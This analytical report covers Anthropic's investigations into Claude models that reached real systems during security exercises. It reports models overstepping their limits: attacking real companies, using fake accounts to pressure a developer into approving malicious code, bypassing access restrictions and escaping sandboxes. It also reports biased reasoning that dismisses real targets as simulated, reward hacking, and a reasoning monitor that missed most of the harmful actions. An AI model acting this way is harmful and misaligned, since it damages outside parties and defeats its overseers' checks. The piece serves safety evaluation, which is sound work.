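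The internal research model investigated at greater length whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was looking at a sealed replica. It treated 31% of the evidence it gathered as pointing to the real internet, whereas a separate copy of the model put the figure at 66%. Each time Anthropic asked whether its reasoning had been biased, the model at least partly conceded that it had.

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but was mistaken about having permission. It inferred that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network and the names matched. The early version of Opus 4.6 also treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, but it had first tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so failed because of a misconfiguration, and seven later attempts to give up also failed.

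Anthropic found that the models showed *biased reasoning*, meaning they read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and *recklessness*, meaning they pressed on with a task even when that could do harm. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it had done. In its first account, published in July, Anthropic had treated the incidents more as operational failures and accepted that the models thought their targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

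Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not stated. In 19% of the actions where the model called its environment simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into sentences produced text to the effect that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

### Goal, belief or surroundings

To find out what had driven the models, Anthropic edited the transcripts at important points and let the models continue from there.

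| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It said they might be real far more often (88%, up from about 11%), but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a host was on the public internet | It never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model | None, starting where it had recognized a real company | It stopped in 5.5% of runs |
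| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped in every run |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was long established | It engaged with the real site in 67% of runs, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

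Opus 4.7's false belief about permission seems to have mattered most, because correcting it stopped the attacks. But the model rarely checked whether it had permission, so its concern for permission did little good until someone raised the subject. The internal research model's behavior also depended on a false belief, and the model had no easy way to stop the task. When Anthropic told it that it could abandon the task if the environment had failed, it did so in every run soon after its target went down.

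An explanation in terms of the model's goal fits Mythos 5 better than it fits the other models. If Mythos 5 had cared much about avoiding harm to outsiders, a serious possibility that they were real should have slowed it down, but it slowed down only when it was nearly certain they were.

A simpler explanation, which requires neither a goal nor a belief, is that models may tend to continue whatever they have been doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave outside systems alone, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between. The editing experiments cannot exclude this explanation, because they all start from transcripts in which the model is already well into a course of action.

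Others blame the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that it had given the models false information and that all four incidents came from one supplier's exercises. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But fixing the environment would have left the models just as ready to explain away evidence, and nobody would have discovered that tendency.

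The internal research model's decision to stop was itself lucky. Its recognition of a real company explains why it stopped, because it never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one. In that respect its success resembles Henry's. But Greco would say that a model which stops in 5.5% of runs lacks the ability to stop. Each of those runs lasted up to ten actions. If every further stretch of ten gave the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

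1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the decisions were closely linked, a model that carried on at first might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know how closely they are linked.

### How much the earlier record depended on sealed exercises

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. To test the models in less favorable conditions, Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

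Both sets of figures can be accurate if the harmful conduct was always likely under certain conditions, but those conditions were rare. In that case, much of the earlier good record was environmental luck. Anthropic had never before tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The 82% figure probably overestimates the rate in a real exercise of this kind, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct.

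Training may have been a benign environment too. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites, so a model that assumes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by saying, correctly, that nothing around it was real. The same assumption was false on the internet. But this conduct became less common as training went on, so training does not appear to have rewarded it consistently, and Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

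Anthropic found one decision that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The other version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so the tests available at the time could not reliably distinguish the two. Employees found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake, since later experiments showed that more training on accepting failure reduces biased reasoning.

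Newer models did severe harm in the simulated exercise only when they had correctly stated that it was a simulation. Their improvement over older models could reflect better training or evaluation awareness. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disagree about which it is, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

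That dispute arose from another incident, in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. An accidental connection cannot explain those runs, so the incident is evidence against blaming everything on one supplier's mistake.

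Even so, incidents are a poor basis for comparing models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that the cases did not come from a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks, and Anthropic had trained them months apart. Developers can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the case of the early Opus 4.6, which its staff discovered while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. METR has since agreed to investigate all four cases, with access to transcripts and employees.

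### Workarounds in ordinary tasks

In September, Anthropic thought that misconduct like this was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges that cybersecurity exercises favor models that persist and work around obstacles. One might therefore hope that the problem would be limited to these exercises.

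The following month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described similar but milder conduct. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or special access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects.

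According to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developer forum, the tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as instructed and went around the restriction instead of stopping. A goal of finishing the task whatever the obstacle would explain both these cases and the break-ins. The same goal would do no harm in the many tasks that a model can finish by permitted means.

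Unclear instructions are the main alternative explanation. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had specified which actions were allowed. A model that misjudges an unstated limit may have the intended goal but lack information. But people give models vague tasks every day, so this explanation offers little reassurance about ordinary use. A collection of failures also cannot show how often Claude encountered a similar restriction and stopped.

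The September experiments offer some support for the goal-based explanation. In simulated programming tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to escape its permitted environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking during training is the main reason for such differences. It also tested models on a simplified version of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's production models repeated the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained in reward hacking did in 38% of runs.

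### Limited ability as a reason for low risk

A model can also be harmless because it lacks the skill to do harm. Shah and colleagues' tree-cutting agent did no damage while it was bad at cutting trees, and METR thinks something similar may be true of much more capable models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

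Suppose a model pursues a proxy that calls for a harmful action in a share s of situations, and that it always tries but succeeds with probability c. Then

rate of harm = s × c

If s and c are both 1%, the model does harm once in 10,000 situations, and there is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials will show no harm. If its successor pursues the same proxy but succeeds half the time, the rate of harm rises to 0.5%, which is 50 times as high.

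Testers can partly solve this problem by counting attempts as well as successes. In this example, they should expect about 30 attempts in 3,000 trials with either model. But a model that can tell it would fail may not try, and then its record will show no harm or attempts until it becomes more capable.

Such a model is like True Temp, who could not easily be wrong but deserves no credit for it. The model could not easily do harm, but its goal and judgment do not explain why. This can be good protection as long as the model stays the same and its surroundings contain no easier targets. Developers can learn little from it about a stronger model trained the same way.

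Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself relies partly on the models' limited ability. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it acknowledges that these may be greater than Anthropic believes and may change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also argues, from experience with earlier models and from how it trained the current ones, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR's doubts do not show that this is false. A model can be both well aligned and too weak to do much harm, and then nobody can tell from its record how much each contributed to the lack of harm.

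METR wrote a fairly brief review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic found a weakness of this kind when it analyzed the PyPI incident. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning mentioned a simulation and this led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. The monitor flagged about half of them when the reasoning was removed.

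### Differences between models and between scenarios

Giving many models the same tasks avoids some of the problems of comparing incidents. Anthropic tested eight of its models on both the simulated capture-the-flag exercise and the simulated programming tasks.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the permitted environment in the programming tasks |
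|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Good conduct in one test did not guarantee good conduct in the other. Someone who tested Mythos 5.1 only on the programming tasks would have seen an excellent record, but the model did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking of the models, because the results depend on how its automated auditor works. The figures also do not directly measure the models' goals, since a low score could come from better training or from recognizing the test.

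An average over many scenarios can hide such differences. Suppose a test for cheating has 25 scenarios that count equally. A model could score 4% by cheating in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating in 4% of the runs of every scenario. In the first case, someone whose work never resembles that scenario would see no cheating and would unknowingly be relying on a benign environment. In the second, anyone who used the model enough would see it cheat.
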